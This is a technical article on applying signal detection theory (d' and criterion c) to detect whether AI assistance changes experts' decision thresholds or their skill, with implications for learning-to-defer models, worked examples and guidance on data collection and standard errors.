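# Measuring whether AI assistance changes experts' decision thresholds or their skill, and what each change means for deferral models

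## Decision thresholds, skill and deferral to experts

Many experts answer the same yes-or-no question about case after case. A radiologist decides whether a mammogram shows cancer, an airport screener whether a bag holds a weapon, and a general practitioner whether a cough needs an urgent referral. Artificial intelligence (AI) can now advise these experts by showing them a score or a verdict before they answer, or it can sort the cases by answering some itself and handing the rest to the expert.

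Either arrangement can change how experts answer in two ways. They may come to demand more or less evidence before saying yes, or they may become better or worse at telling the two kinds of case apart. Signal detection theory, a statistical framework that psychologists first applied to hearing and vision, measures each change separately. The difference matters to anyone who runs a sorting system, because the system contains an estimate of the expert based on past answers.

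### Deferral models

A deferral model answers some cases itself and passes the others to an expert. Its classifier predicts the answer, and its rejector decides whether to use that prediction or pass the case to the expert. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) introduced the idea as "learning to defer" in *Predict Responsibly*. Earlier programs with an option to pass used it whenever their own confidence was low, which makes sense only if the expert does better. For example, a program that screens for melanoma may be poor at recognising the unpigmented kind. If the doctor is even worse at recognising that kind, the program should answer even when its confidence is low. A good rejector therefore needs an estimate of the expert's accuracy as well as the classifier's.

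In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, Mozannar and Sontag (2020) train a classifier and a rejector together on records that each contain a case, its correct answer and the expert's answer. The ideal rejector hands a case to the expert whenever the expert is at least as likely as the classifier to get it right. Because training uses only whether the expert was right or wrong, it yields an estimate of how often the expert is right on cases that look alike, but not of which way the expert errs.

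All this assumes that the expert stays the same. Madras and colleagues describe the human decision-maker as "a fixed, unknown black-box". If the expert changes after deployment, the rejector keeps sending cases that the expert no longer handles well and holding back cases that the expert now handles better. A check on the incoming X-rays does not detect this problem, because the images have not changed.

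Researchers have begun to drop the assumption that experts' performance is constant. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) allows experts' accuracy and availability to change over time, and *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) makes accuracy depend on workload, rising at first as the person warms up and later falling. In *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026) tested deferral models for chest X-rays with a simulated radiologist whose accuracy falls over each working day and recovers less towards the end of the week. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, a standard deferral model scored 0.792 and one with a separate rejector for each part of the day scored 0.837.

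Mou and colleagues deliberately exaggerated the radiologist's drift to widen the gap between the drift-aware and standard models. But they also narrowed the gap by training the standard model on the fresh and tired expert averaged together, whereas a model trained entirely before a change would have no data on the changed expert. In a second test, with everyday photographs, they replayed the real answers of three annotators. The drift-aware model gained 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 percentage points of accuracy, though with 200 answers per person the smallest gain could be noise.

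Fatigue can affect experts with or without AI, but deferring to them can also change how they decide. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) asked 259 clinicians to choose treatments for patients described in short written cases. The patients' breathing had failed from one or more of three possible causes. Each clinician first treated three patients without AI. In the later cases, one group saw the AI's predictions except for those likely to be wrong, which were replaced by a message that the model deferred to the clinician. For the conditions on which the model deferred, these clinicians failed to give 42% of needed treatments, against 31% without AI, while the share of unneeded treatments they gave hardly changed (41% against 40%). This contradicts the usual assumption in simulations of deferral that clinicians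 who read such a message act as if there were no AI.

The mix of cases that a rejector sends to people can itself affect their accuracy. Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *Too Much of the Same*, trained three kinds of deferral model on chest X-rays in which the rarer class made up about 3% of the training images. When set to defer 10% of all cases, the models deferred 38% to 48% of the rare ones. The team then had 226 people, who were recruited online and were not astronomers, sort 150 galaxy images into smooth and non-smooth. Participants who got an even mix were right 75% of the time, compared with 65% for those who got nine smooth galaxies for every non-smooth one.

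Did these people apply a different standard, or did they see less well? Percentages of this sort cannot settle it.

### Evidence, a cutoff and four outcomes

Suppose an expert's impression of how strongly each case points to yes is a single number. Positive cases produce higher numbers on average than negative ones, but the two distributions overlap. On a scan, for example, some harmless shadows look worse than some tumours. No rule can be right every time within the overlap, so the expert can only choose a cutoff and say yes to every case above it.

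Sometimes the evidence is a score that anyone can read. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give the example of a psychologist who diagnoses attention deficit hyperactivity disorder when a child scores 10 or more on a behaviour checklist. More often only the expert has access to the evidence, and an outsider has to infer the overlap and the cutoff from the expert's answers.

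Those answers fall into four groups. A yes to a positive case is a hit and a no is a miss. A yes to a negative case is a false alarm and a no is a correct rejection. The hit rate is the share of positive cases that the expert calls positive, and the false-alarm rate is the share of negative cases that the expert calls positive. These two rates are enough to describe all four groups, because the remaining positive cases are misses and the remaining negative cases are correct rejections.

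Lowering the cutoff raises both the hit rate and the false-alarm rate. Plotting the hit rate against the false-alarm rate for every cutoff gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. Metz (1979), in *Applications of ROC Analysis in Diagnostic Image Evaluation*, marks three points on the curve for a reader of medical images: a strict one, where the reader calls a case positive only when almost certain, a moderate one, and a relaxed one, where any suspicion is enough. An expert of fixed skill can move along the curve by changing the cutoff but cannot leave it. To find more tumours while raising fewer false alarms, the expert needs distributions that overlap less, which give a different curve.

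### The two formulas

We now assume that both distributions are normal (bell-shaped) and have the same standard deviation. We use that standard deviation as the unit of length and put the mean of the negative cases at zero. The mean of the positive cases is then at d' (pronounced "d prime"), the expert's sensitivity.

The formulas use the function z, which turns a proportion into a distance. z(p) is the point on a standard normal curve that has a proportion p of the area to its left. Half the area lies to the left of the middle, so z(0.50) is 0. z(0.80) is 0.84 and z(0.10) is −1.28. Any spreadsheet can calculate z.

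Let the cutoff lie at a point k. The false-alarm rate is the area of the negative distribution to the right of k, which makes k equal to −z(false-alarm rate). The hit rate is the area of the positive distribution to the right of the same point. Seen from the mean of that distribution the cutoff lies at k − d', so k − d' equals −z(hit rate). Subtracting the second equation from the first leaves

d' = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate).

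The neutral point, at which the two curves cross and the evidence favours neither answer, lies halfway between the means, at d'/2. The criterion c is the distance of the cutoff from there, k − d'/2, which works out as

c = −0.5 [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)].

A negative c means the expert is lenient and says yes even when the evidence leans slightly towards no, while a positive c means the expert is strict. Kostopoulou, Nurek and colleagues (2018) point out in *Referral Decision Making of General Practitioners* that the analyst derives c from the doctor's answers, so the doctor need not have set it. Estimates of c and d' both carry sampling error, and if the two distributions differ in width, d' will shift with the criterion even when the overlap stays the same.

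From here on, "sensitivity" means d'. In medicine, the word means the true-positive rate, or hit rate, and specificity is one minus the false-alarm rate. A radiologist who only becomes more lenient therefore gains sensitivity in the medical sense while d' stays the same.

### Three readers

The baseline reader in this example is a radiologist who, before AI is introduced, calls 80% of cancers and 10% of healthy cases positive. With the values of z above, d' is 0.84 + 1.28 = 2.12 and c is −0.5 × (0.84 − 1.28) = 0.22, so this reader is slightly strict. A d' of about 2 is realistic for a radiologist. Raat, Farr and colleagues (2021), in *Comparable prediction of breast cancer risk*, cite laboratory studies in which radiologists with unlimited viewing time reached 1.9 on mammograms and 2.5 on chest radiographs. Other tasks are much harder. The 216 general practitioners whom Kostopoulou and colleagues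 tested on possible lung cancer averaged 0.77, and individuals ranged from −0.28, which is below chance, to 1.91.

Now let the baseline reader start work with an AI and change in one of two ways.

The lenient reader distinguishes the two kinds of case as well as before but requires less evidence to call a case positive. The cutoff drops from 1.28 to 0.88, while the distributions stay the same. More cases of both kinds fall above the cutoff, so the hit rate rises to 0.89 and the false-alarm rate to 0.19. Sensitivity (d') is still 2.12, and the criterion (c) is now −0.18.

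The weaker reader keeps the same criterion, c = 0.22, but the distributions are closer together and d' has fallen to 1.60. The hit rate falls to 0.72. The false-alarm rate rises to 0.15, even though the reader has not become more lenient, because c is measured from the midpoint between the two means. That midpoint has moved down from 1.06 to 0.80, and the cutoff has moved down with it.

| Reader | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d' | c | Accuracy at 50% prevalence | Accuracy at 5% prevalence |
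|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.80 | 0.10 | 2.12 | 0.22 | 85% | 90% |
| Lenient | 0.89 | 0.19 | 2.12 | −0.18 | 85% | 82% |
| Weaker | 0.72 | 0.15 | 1.60 | 0.22 | 78% | 84% |

(The rates in the table have two decimals and the other columns come from unrounded rates, so anyone who recalculates d' from the table will get 2.10 for the lenient reader and 1.62 for the weaker one.)

Both changed readers raise more false alarms than the baseline reader, so the false-alarm rate alone is not enough to tell which change took place. Mou and colleagues cite a mammography workshop with 197 radiologists in which specificity fell from 82.74% in the early morning to 71.70% in the late morning, meaning the false-alarm rate rose from about 17% to about 28%. The radiologists may have been tiring, or they may have become more willing to call a case positive, and telling which would require their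 hit rates.

The hit rate has the same defect. In *Beyond detection rate* (2025), Skinner and Giesbrecht examine the classic finding that people watching for rare signals detect fewer of them over time. Psychologists have long attributed this to declining sensitivity, but a stricter criterion would also lower the hit rate. Researchers can use the false-alarm rate to tell the two apart, because it rises if sensitivity has dropped and falls if the criterion has become stricter. However, people in these experiments often raise almost no false alarms to begin with, so the rate can barely fall and the two explanations look alike.

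### Why accuracy cannot separate the two changes

More than forty years ago, Metz objected to judging experts only by the share of cases they get right. If 5% of patients have a disease, a physician who always answers no without looking at anything is right 95% of the time, which is more often than any of the three readers in the table.

Accuracy is a weighted sum of two kinds of success, and the weights come from the prevalence, the share of cases that are truly positive:

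accuracy = prevalence × hit rate + (1 − prevalence) × (1 − false-alarm rate).

At 50% prevalence, the miss rate and the false-alarm rate count equally toward accuracy. The lenient reader's extra hits offset the extra false alarms, and accuracy stays at about 85%, so a hospital that tracked only accuracy would conclude that nothing had changed. At 5% prevalence, the same reader appears much worse. Among 1,000 cases, 50 are positive and 950 are negative. The baseline reader misses 10 cancers and raises 95 false alarms. The lenient reader misses only about 5 but raises about 180 false alarms, and the weaker reader misses 14 and raises about 146. If all errors are weighted equally, the lenient reader has the lowest accuracy, at 82% against 84% for the weaker reader, despite having lost no skill and finding the most cancers.

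The lenient reader and the weaker reader are equally accurate at a point between these two prevalences, which the formula gives as about 17%. At that prevalence, each is right on 82% of cases, and the baseline reader is right on 88%.

Metz gives another hypothetical example of such a tie, in which two diagnostic tests on 1,200 patients, 200 of them ill, are both 87% accurate. Test A finds 140 of the ill patients and raises 100 false alarms, while test B finds 80 and raises 40, so a hospital choosing between them would probably not consider them equivalent. By the formulas above, d' is about 1.8 for test A and 1.5 for test B, and c is about 0.4 for test A and 1.0 for test B. Test B is therefore both less discriminating and much stricter.

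A rejector has the same problem because it also estimates accuracy, only for one sort of case at a time. Suppose 17% of a batch of cases are positive and the classifier can't tell from the images which ones. The classifier does best by answering no to every case, which makes it right 83% of the time. If the baseline reader's usual rates hold in this batch, the reader is right on 88%, so the rejector should defer the batch to the reader. After either change, the reader is right on 82%. Deferring used to raise accuracy by five points, but now it lowers accuracy by about half a point and takes up the expert's time. A rejector trained on the expert's old answers will keep deferring anyway. Monitoring the expert's accuracy would reveal the drop from 88% to 82%, but not whether the expert now finds more or fewer cancers than before.

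The two experiments on deferral show how much the formulas can add, even when applied crudely to group averages. If "smooth" counts as the positive answer in the galaxy task, the participants of Pesenti and colleagues had a hit rate of 0.72 and a false-alarm rate of about 0.22 with an even mix, and rates of 0.62 and 0.14 with mostly smooth galaxies. In both groups d' is about 1.4, while c rises from about 0.1 to about 0.4. Accuracy fell by ten points with almost no loss of sensitivity. People who saw long runs of smooth galaxies became reluctant to say "smooth" again, which fits the explanation Pesenti and colleagues favour, that people distrust a string of identical answers. In the group that saw mostly non-smooth galaxies, the criterion moved the other way and d' may have fallen slightly, to about 1.2.

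Jabbour and colleagues describe a shift among clinicians towards undertreatment, which sounds like a stricter criterion. Calculated from their averages, c moves slightly in that direction, from −0.12 without AI to 0.01 when the AI deferred. But d' falls from 0.75 to 0.43, so most of the change seems to be in how well the clinicians distinguished patients who needed a treatment from those who did not. The uncertainty is large (the 95% interval for the false-alarm rate without AI runs from 18% to 67%), so the second decimal place is unreliable, and perhaps the first is too. Still, the verbal description suggests a stricter criterion, while the calculation suggests mainly a reduced ability to identify who needs treatment, which telling clinicians to treat more readily would not fix.

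It is useful to measure both threshold and skill because they respond to different remedies. Kostopoulou and colleagues note that instructions, mandates and incentives can move a doctor's threshold, whereas skill improves only when doctors get evidence that separates the cases better. In their study, doctors at the practices whose urgent referrals most often turned out to be cancer had stricter thresholds for referral but showed no sign of greater skill, so a policy that rewarded those practices would have rewarded caution about referral. Similarly, quality inspectors detect fewer faulty items as a shift goes on. Stanislaw and Todorov report that the cause is usually a change in threshold, and the remedies that work for this would fail if the inspectors had become less able to tell faulty items from good ones.

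The owner of a deferral model has a similar choice between recalibrating and retraining it. Recalibration changes a few numbers in the deployed model, such as the expert's estimated error rates, without changing how the model ranks cases. Retraining requires collecting new answers from the expert, then refitting the rejector, and sometimes the classifier too, on those answers.

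## Collecting data that can tell the two changes apart

The formulas for d' and c use only a hit rate and a false-alarm rate, but an expert who works with an AI has three pairs of these rates: one for unaided performance before deployment, one for performance after deployment on cases answered without seeing the AI's output, and one for aided performance.

### Which performance a deferral model needs

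Comparing an expert's unaided answers from before and after deployment shows whether the expert has changed. Comparing aided and unaided answers from the same period shows how the AI's output affects the answers while it is on the screen. A hospital that has only unaided answers from before deployment and aided answers from after it will measure a mixture of both effects. If a reader's criterion becomes more lenient once the AI is in use, such a hospital cannot tell whether the reader would return to the old criterion on a day when the AI is down.

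A deferral model requires the expert's rates on the cases it defers, measured under the conditions in which the expert sees them. If the expert answers deferred cases without the AI's output, the relevant rates are for unaided performance after deployment. Answers from before deployment can be used instead only if the expert has not changed. If the expert sees the AI's prediction, the relevant rates are for aided performance on deferred cases. An average over all cases is not a good substitute, because a rejector tends to defer the cases on which the AI is weakest.

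Jabbour and colleagues showed one group of clinicians all the AI's predictions, including those the system would otherwise have withheld, about 89% of which were wrong. In the cases with these normally withheld predictions, the clinicians missed 41% of needed treatments and gave 55% of unneeded ones. These rates give a d' of about 0.1, compared with 0.75 without AI and 0.43 when the AI deferred. Because clinicians performed differently without AI than when it deferred, unaided answers for a deferral model should come from experts who see the same deferral message as in their daily work. The effect of that message may also wear off. When the AI deferred, the miss rate rose by only 2 percentage points among clinicians who had used decision-support software before, compared with 13 points among the rest, though the experienced group also differed in age and training.

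*Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2021) reports a different pattern in an image-based conservation task. Telling people that the model had deferred improved their performance, but also showing them its uncertain prediction could harm it. The researchers did not expect this to hold for other datasets or levels of expertise, and the benefit of the deferral message did not carry over to the clinicians. An error rate measured with one way of presenting deferred cases can't be applied to another.

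*Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) presents a deferral model that estimates a separate error rate for every combination of expert and advice, because the expert who does best alone may not be the one who does best with advice. Standard deferral models treat the information available to each expert as fixed.

A running system also supplies a skewed sample of unaided answers. Mou and colleagues point out that it can check the expert's answers only on the cases it defers, and that even this feedback may be late, inaccurate or missing. Because the rejector picked those cases, the expert's rates on them may not hold for the rest. Sending the expert a small random share of all cases, whatever the rejector recommends, would also provide unaided answers on cases the rejector would not have deferred.

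### Comparing answers with and without the AI

Laboratory studies mostly use a crossover design. Each reader answers half the cases with the AI's output and half without, then switches after a washout period, a break meant to let the reader forget the images. For studies of detection software in radiology, the US Food and Drug Administration's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022) recommends a break of at least four weeks. The nine readers in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* waited 45 days on average. In *Bringing light to the reading room*, a study of room lighting, the break was more than six months because earlier work had shown that readers recognise images they have seen recently.

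Every reader judges every case with and without AI, so differences in case difficulty or reader skill can't be mistaken for an effect of the AI. The FDA suggests asking readers first for the yes-or-no decision they would make in the clinic, then for a rating. In *Assistive AI in Lung Cancer Screening*, for example, readers scored their suspicion of cancer from 0 to 100. Ratings give several points on the ROC curve instead of the single point from a yes or no, so researchers can check whether the two distributions are equally wide.

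A crossover study measures the immediate effect of the AI's output, but not how a year of working with the AI changes a reader, because both sessions fall within a few months. Readers also know that no patient depends on their answers, and the test set usually contains far more positive cases than a clinic sees, which alone can shift the criterion. The difference between aided and unaided results is therefore more trustworthy than the absolute values in either condition.

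A before-and-after comparison of unaided answers can detect a lasting change in real work, and researchers have used it to ask whether doctors who perform colonoscopies lose skill after getting used to AI. But patients, staff, equipment and the AI itself may also change in the meantime. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports ten software updates, including three to the AI models, during a German study that ran for about 20 months. A comparison group of experts who work without the AI over the same period would reveal changes that affect everyone, but not those specific to one hospital's cases or staff.

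Switching the aid off at random avoids this problem, because aided and unaided answers then come from the same weeks. In *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, 107 radiologists each read 60 chest X-ray cases in four blocks of 15, with or without AI and with or without the patient's history, in random order. Nobody read a case twice, so the study needed no washout period, but it could not compare a radiologist's aided and unaided answers to the same case. The blocks also differ in difficulty by chance, and averaging out this noise takes more cases. In a live service, randomizing the aid this way measures both aided and unaided performance after deployment. Adding answers collected before deployment gives all three pairs of rates. However, the service must sometimes withhold a tool that its operators believe is helpful.

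A quicker design asks readers for a first answer before showing them the AI's. *Who Goes First?* (2022) compared this two-step workflow with one that shows the AI's findings from the start, using 19 veterinary radiologists. Each case yields an unaided and an aided answer within minutes, but readers give the first one knowing they will see the AI's next. The FDA warns that readers may hold back a yes at this stage, which makes the AI look more useful than it is. The first answers would then show a stricter criterion than truly unaided ones. The remedy is to withhold the AI's output on a random share of cases and tell readers which ones only after their first answer. Even then, part of the improvement in the second answer may come from the extra time spent looking.

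The AI's output must also be fixed before the expert answers. Otherwise the AI may repeat the expert's answer, which gives the expert no independent evidence. In *From Tool to Teammate*, clinicians diagnosed cases with an AI that gave its opinion either before or after theirs. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's output included all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses 3% of the time when the AI went first and 48% of the time when it went second.

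Unaided first answers can also reduce the number of aided answers a study needs. Montreuil and colleagues give an example that fits a reader who answers every case unaided, then answers a random subset again with the AI. Suppose the unaided answer is wrong on 20% of cases. The aided answer is wrong on 10% of the cases the reader first got right and 60% of the cases the reader first got wrong. The aided error rate is then 0.8 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.60 = 0.20, and this estimate uses every case. Doing the calculation separately for positive and negative cases gives the miss rate and the false-alarm rate.

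The German software collects something close to a first answer. When a radiologist calls an examination unsuspicious and the AI strongly disagrees, the software shows an alert and the radiologist reconsiders. In the AI group, the AI found 3,959 examinations suspicious enough for an alert. Radiologists saw 2,233 of these alerts and accepted 1,077, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. But the alert can only change answers from unsuspicious to suspicious, so the final answers will look more lenient than the first ones. Radiologists also give their first answers with some AI help, because their worklist already shows which examinations the AI has tagged as normal.

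### Planting wrong AI outputs

A good AI is rarely wrong, so ordinary data contain few cases in which an expert had to choose between a wrong output and the evidence in the image. Researchers can create such cases by planting errors. In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, six radiologists read the same 90 chest radiographs in four sessions, at least a month apart, and decided each time whether the patient needed a follow-up scan. Half the patients had lung cancer. The first session had no AI. In the other three, the radiologists believed they were testing different AI programs, but the researchers had written the results themselves and used the same ones each time. They labelled 8 healthy patients abnormal and 4 patients with cancer normal, and the other 78 labels were correct.

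What varied was the presentation. In one session the radiologists heard that the AI's results would stay in the patient's file, in another that they would be deleted, and in the last that they would be kept, with a box drawn around any suspicious area. One radiologist saw through the story, so the researchers analysed the other five. These are the error rates on the 12 cases with wrong labels:

| Condition | Cancers missed (4 cases) | False alarms (8 cases) |
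|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2.7% | 51.4% |
| Results kept | 33.0% | 86.0% |
| Results deleted | 26.7% | 80.5% |
| Results kept, with box | 20.7% | 80.5% |

The first two rows cover only cases the AI labelled wrongly. Putting them straight into the formulas gives a d' of 1.9 without AI and −0.6 with it. This drop to below chance doesn't reflect the radiologists' overall performance, because they did better with AI than without it when the label was correct. A sounder analysis sorts the cases by label. There were 41 cancers and 8 healthy patients labelled abnormal, and 4 cancers and 37 healthy patients labelled normal, so each group has its own hit rate and false-alarm rate. The planted errors make this possible, since a perfect AI would label no healthy patients abnormal and that group would have no false-alarm rate.

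The planted cases yielded only 20 answers on cancers and 40 on healthy patients per session, and the 95% interval for false alarms without AI runs from 19% to 82%. The session without AI always came first and the one with boxes always last, so familiarity with the images could account for part of the differences between sessions. Planted errors also differ from real ones because the researchers chose cases that radiologists were likely to get right unaided, whereas an actual AI may fail on images that people find hard.

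False alarms were more common when radiologists thought the AI's result would be kept on file than when they thought it would be deleted (the difference in misses could be chance). Experts may agree with an AI more readily if they know someone is logging their disagreements, so the logging rules should be the same in every condition.

### Misses that nobody counts

When a radiologist reads a scan as positive, further tests show whether the reading was right, but a negative reading usually doesn't lead to more tests. Hospitals therefore learn about hits and false alarms but not about most misses, and an analysis restricted to the checked cases has verification bias.

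At 5% prevalence, tests confirm 30% of the baseline reader's yes answers but only 20% of the lenient reader's and 20% of the weaker reader's, so this share can't distinguish the lenient reader from the weaker one. The number of cancers found differs, but calculating a hit rate requires the total number of cancers, including the missed ones. An analyst who counts every unchecked case as healthy will calculate a hit rate of 100% for all three readers.

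Long follow-up identifies many of the cancers that screening missed. Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, used records of more than a million women screened in England. Screening found 8,761 cancers, and the cancer registry reported 2,046 more found through symptoms within three years. Counting these lowers the programme's hit rate from an apparent 100% to 81%. This figure is approximate because some of the later cancers may not have been visible at screening and some reports never reach the registry. Three years is also a long time to wait before deciding whether to recalibrate a deferral model.

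A faster method is to check a random sample of the no answers and weight the results accordingly. At low prevalence the sample must be large. In 1,000 cases at 5% prevalence, the baseline reader's 865 no answers include only 10 cancers, so checking one in ten would find about one. Airports insert simulated threats into baggage images, so the truth is known immediately, but the resulting hit rate applies to simulated threats. When a panel of experts decides the truth, the FDA advises against including anyone whose performance is being studied. Some statistical models are designed to estimate skill from partly checked data, but they require further assumptions.

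An AI can also make the checking uneven. In the German study, alerts led to extra tests and biopsies in the AI group. The AI also flagged 3,140 examinations in the control group, but no radiologist saw those alerts. So a cancer that only the AI would have caught counts as a cancer in the AI group, but as a healthy case in the control group until symptoms appear. Eisemann and colleagues expect to need two to three years of follow-up to learn about the missed cancers.

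Incomplete data can still show the direction of a change. If two groups have the same prevalence, and one has more hits and fewer false alarms, its d' must be higher however many cancers both groups missed. In the main German analysis, radiologists with AI found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.7 without. They called back 37.4 women per 1,000 for further tests, against 38.3, which leaves 30.7 false alarms against 32.6. The fall in callbacks is small enough to be chance, but on these figures the AI group found more cancers without becoming more lenient. (The rates describe teams, since two radiologists read each examination and a conference settles doubtful cases.)

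### Experts who choose when to use the tool

This argument requires the two groups to have similar cases, and in the German study they did not. The 119 radiologists could choose for each examination whether to open it in the viewer with AI or in their usual one. An examination counted towards the AI group if at least one of its two readers used the AI viewer. During the study, the researchers learned from feedback sessions that some radiologists first read all examinations tagged as normal in the AI viewer, then read the rest in their usual viewer. They did this because the AI viewer at first lacked a way to enlarge all four images together, and because case conferences ran more smoothly when everyone had marked the images in the same software.

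As a result, 59.4% of examinations in the AI group had a normal tag, compared with 53.3% in the control group, so the control group contained more cancers. The radiologists who favoured the AI viewer may also have differed from the rest in how readily they called women back. Eisemann and colleagues dropped their original analysis and estimated the probability that each examination would be read with AI, given its readers and its tag. They then gave the most weight to examinations that were about as likely to be read with AI as without it.

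| Per 1,000 women | With AI, raw | Without AI, raw | With AI, weighted | Without AI, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found | 6.4 | 6.0 | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Women called back | 44.5 | 38.4 | 37.4 | 38.3 |
| False alarms | 38.1 | 32.4 | 30.7 | 32.6 |

The raw figures show slightly more cancers found and many more false alarms, which looks like a shift to a more lenient criterion. When the figures are weighted to correct for who used the tool and when, the same examinations suggest a gain in d' instead.

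The correction seems to have worked. When the researchers repeated the analysis with a placebo in place of the AI, the "effect" on cancers found was 0.8%, close to the expected zero. But weighting can correct only for recorded reasons for choosing a viewer. If radiologists also glanced at an image and chose the viewer by how difficult it looked, the weights would not account for that. The correction was possible only because the software had computed and stored a prediction for every woman, including those whose radiologists never saw it.

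### Drift within and between sessions

Experts also change over the course of a day, with or without AI. In the English data, which cover 360 readers, the share of women called back fell from 4.66% at the start of a session to 3.69% at the 100th case and 3.24% at the 200th. The time per case fell from 74 to 55 seconds. Breaks partly reset the pattern. The share called back started at about 5% after a night's rest, and at 4.7% when the analysis also counted breaks as short as 20 minutes.

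Taylor-Phillips and colleagues explain this as a criterion that becomes stricter while d' stays the same. A stricter criterion should also reduce the number of cancers detected, and they found no clear drop. But their uncertainty range includes a fall of up to about a fifth over 200 cases, and the shift in criterion would probably reduce detection by less than a tenth. They also cite a Norwegian study in which the number of cancers found fell by 5% and the number of false alarms by 19% over the first 100 cases, which fits a stricter criterion. In the mammography workshop described earlier, false alarms rose during the morning, so it isn't safe to assume which way the criterion will drift.

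Test sets have the same problem. Taylor-Phillips, Elze and colleagues (2014) reanalysed six laboratory studies in *Retrospective Review of the Drop in Observer Detection Performance Over Time*. As readers worked through 100 chest CT scans, their hit rate fell by 41 percentage points, and over the course of 60 bone X-rays, the false-alarm rate fell by 27 points. Sessions of 27 or 50 mammograms did not show this pattern, and the hit rate rose in the shortest sessions.

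If the AI is always on in the second half of a session, an analyst will mistake this drift for an effect of the AI. Randomising the order of cases and conditions prevents that. A deferral model could also cause such a shift indirectly. It may shorten sessions by taking over part of the workload, which would keep readers in the early, more lenient stretch. Their false-alarm rate would then rise even though the AI did not influence how they judged any single case.

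### What to record for each case

The record should begin well before deployment, because nobody can collect those unaided answers later. For each case it should contain at least the following:

| Entry | Use |
|---|---|
| Case, expert, and the times of opening and answering | Gives the position in the session and the time since the last break |
| Why the case went to this expert, and how probable that was | Separates the rejector's choices from random ones and supplies weights |
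| The AI's output and software version, stored before the expert answers, even if nobody sees it | Allows correction for self-selected use and reveals updates |
| What the expert saw, and when: nothing, a deferral message, a tag or a prediction | Sorts answers into aided and unaided |
| The expert's first answer and final answer, each as yes or no plus a rating | Gives hit and false-alarm rates, and several points on the ROC curve |
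| The true answer, its source and its date | Allows later corrections as follow-up comes in |
| The reason for checking: the expert's yes, the AI's flag, a random audit or routine follow-up | Shows which misses could have gone uncounted |

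## Calculating criterion and sensitivity, with their errors

With a record like this, an analyst can calculate d' and c for any expert, period and viewing condition in a few minutes. Telling whether a difference between two periods is more than chance is harder, and usually takes more positive cases than a hospital has.

### From counts to d' and c

The analyst first counts one expert's hits, misses, false alarms and correct rejections in one period, separately for aided and unaided answers. Suppose the baseline reader has answered 100 positive and 100 negative cases, with 80 hits and 10 false alarms. If the hospital checked only one in ten of the "no" answers, each of those checked answers counts ten times, and the simple error formula below no longer applies.

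Rates of 0 and 1 need correcting next, because z is infinite for both. Analysts commonly use one of two corrections. The log-linear rule adds 0.5 to each of the four counts, so the hit rate becomes (hits + 0.5) / (positive cases + 1), and likewise for false alarms. The 1/(2N) rule changes only rates of 0 and 1, replacing 0 with 1/(2N) and 1 with 1 − 1/(2N), where N is the rate's denominator before correction.

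Hautus (1995), in *Corrections for extreme proportions and their biasing effects on estimated values*, compared the log-linear and 1/(2N) rules by simulation. The log-linear rule was usually less biased and always underestimated d', while the 1/(2N) rule could underestimate or overestimate it. With a true d' of 1, a false-alarm rate of 95% and 100 trials, the 1/(2N) rule gave an average estimate of 0.56. But few experts say yes to 95% of negative cases, and Suero, Privado and Botella (2017), in *Methods to estimate the variance of some indices*, prefer the 1/(2N) rule partly because such extreme criteria are unrealistic.

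The choice between the two corrections often matters little. If a reader finds 16 of 20 cancers and raises no false alarms on 20 healthy cases, d' is 2.77 by the log-linear rule and 2.80 by the other. Both depend on an arbitrary constant, which matters more. In *The sampling distribution of d'*, Miller (1996) also tried replacing a count of zero with 0.0001, which would give this reader a d' of 5.26. Discarding results that need a correction also biases the estimate. Miller recommends collecting enough cases that the correction stops mattering, about 50 to 100 of each kind when d' is below 3.

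A study should apply the same rule in every period, and if the periods are small, they should have similar numbers of cases. Miller simulated experiments in which everyone had the same d' of 2.56, but half the people answered 20 cases of each kind and the other half answered 80. The group with fewer cases had a significantly higher measured d' in 8.8% of the experiments, when chance alone should produce 2.5%. A hospital that compares a short trial before deployment with a long period after it could therefore wrongly conclude that skill had fallen.

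The analyst then puts the rates into the formulas for d' and c. The baseline reader has a d' of 2.12 and a c of 0.22 with uncorrected rates, and the log-linear rule lowers these to 2.09 and 0.21. The examples below use uncorrected rates.

### Standard errors

Another 200 cases would give the same reader slightly different rates. The usual formula for the resulting variance of d' is

variance of d' = H(1 − H) / [P × φ(z(H))²] + F(1 − F) / [N × φ(z(F))²],

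where H and F are the hit and false-alarm rates, P and N are the numbers of positive and negative cases, and φ(x) is the height of the standard normal curve at x. H(1 − H)/P is the ordinary variance of a proportion. Dividing by φ² converts it to the z scale, on which a small change in a rate counts for more near 0 or 1 than near the middle.

For the baseline reader, the two terms are 0.020 and 0.029. Their sum is 0.050, and the square root of that sum is the standard error, 0.22.

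The standard error of c is half that of d', here 0.11. The hit rate and the false-alarm rate come from different cases, so their errors are independent, and the sum of their z values has the same variance as their difference, d'. Since c is minus half that sum, its variance is a quarter of the variance of d'. The 95% intervals run from 1.69 to 2.56 for d' and from about 0 to 0.44 for c, so 200 cases are barely enough to show that this reader is strict.

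Miller found the formula accurate enough for confidence intervals when d' is at most 2.5 and there are more than 50 to 100 cases of each kind. But Suero and colleagues found that it overstated the variance by 140% on average with only 30 cases of each kind, a d' of 3 and a criterion half a unit from neutral. They recommend Miller's exact method, which calculates z for every possible number of hits (after correction) and weights the results by their binomial probabilities to get the variance of z. It does the same for false alarms and adds the two variances.

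### How large a change a check can detect

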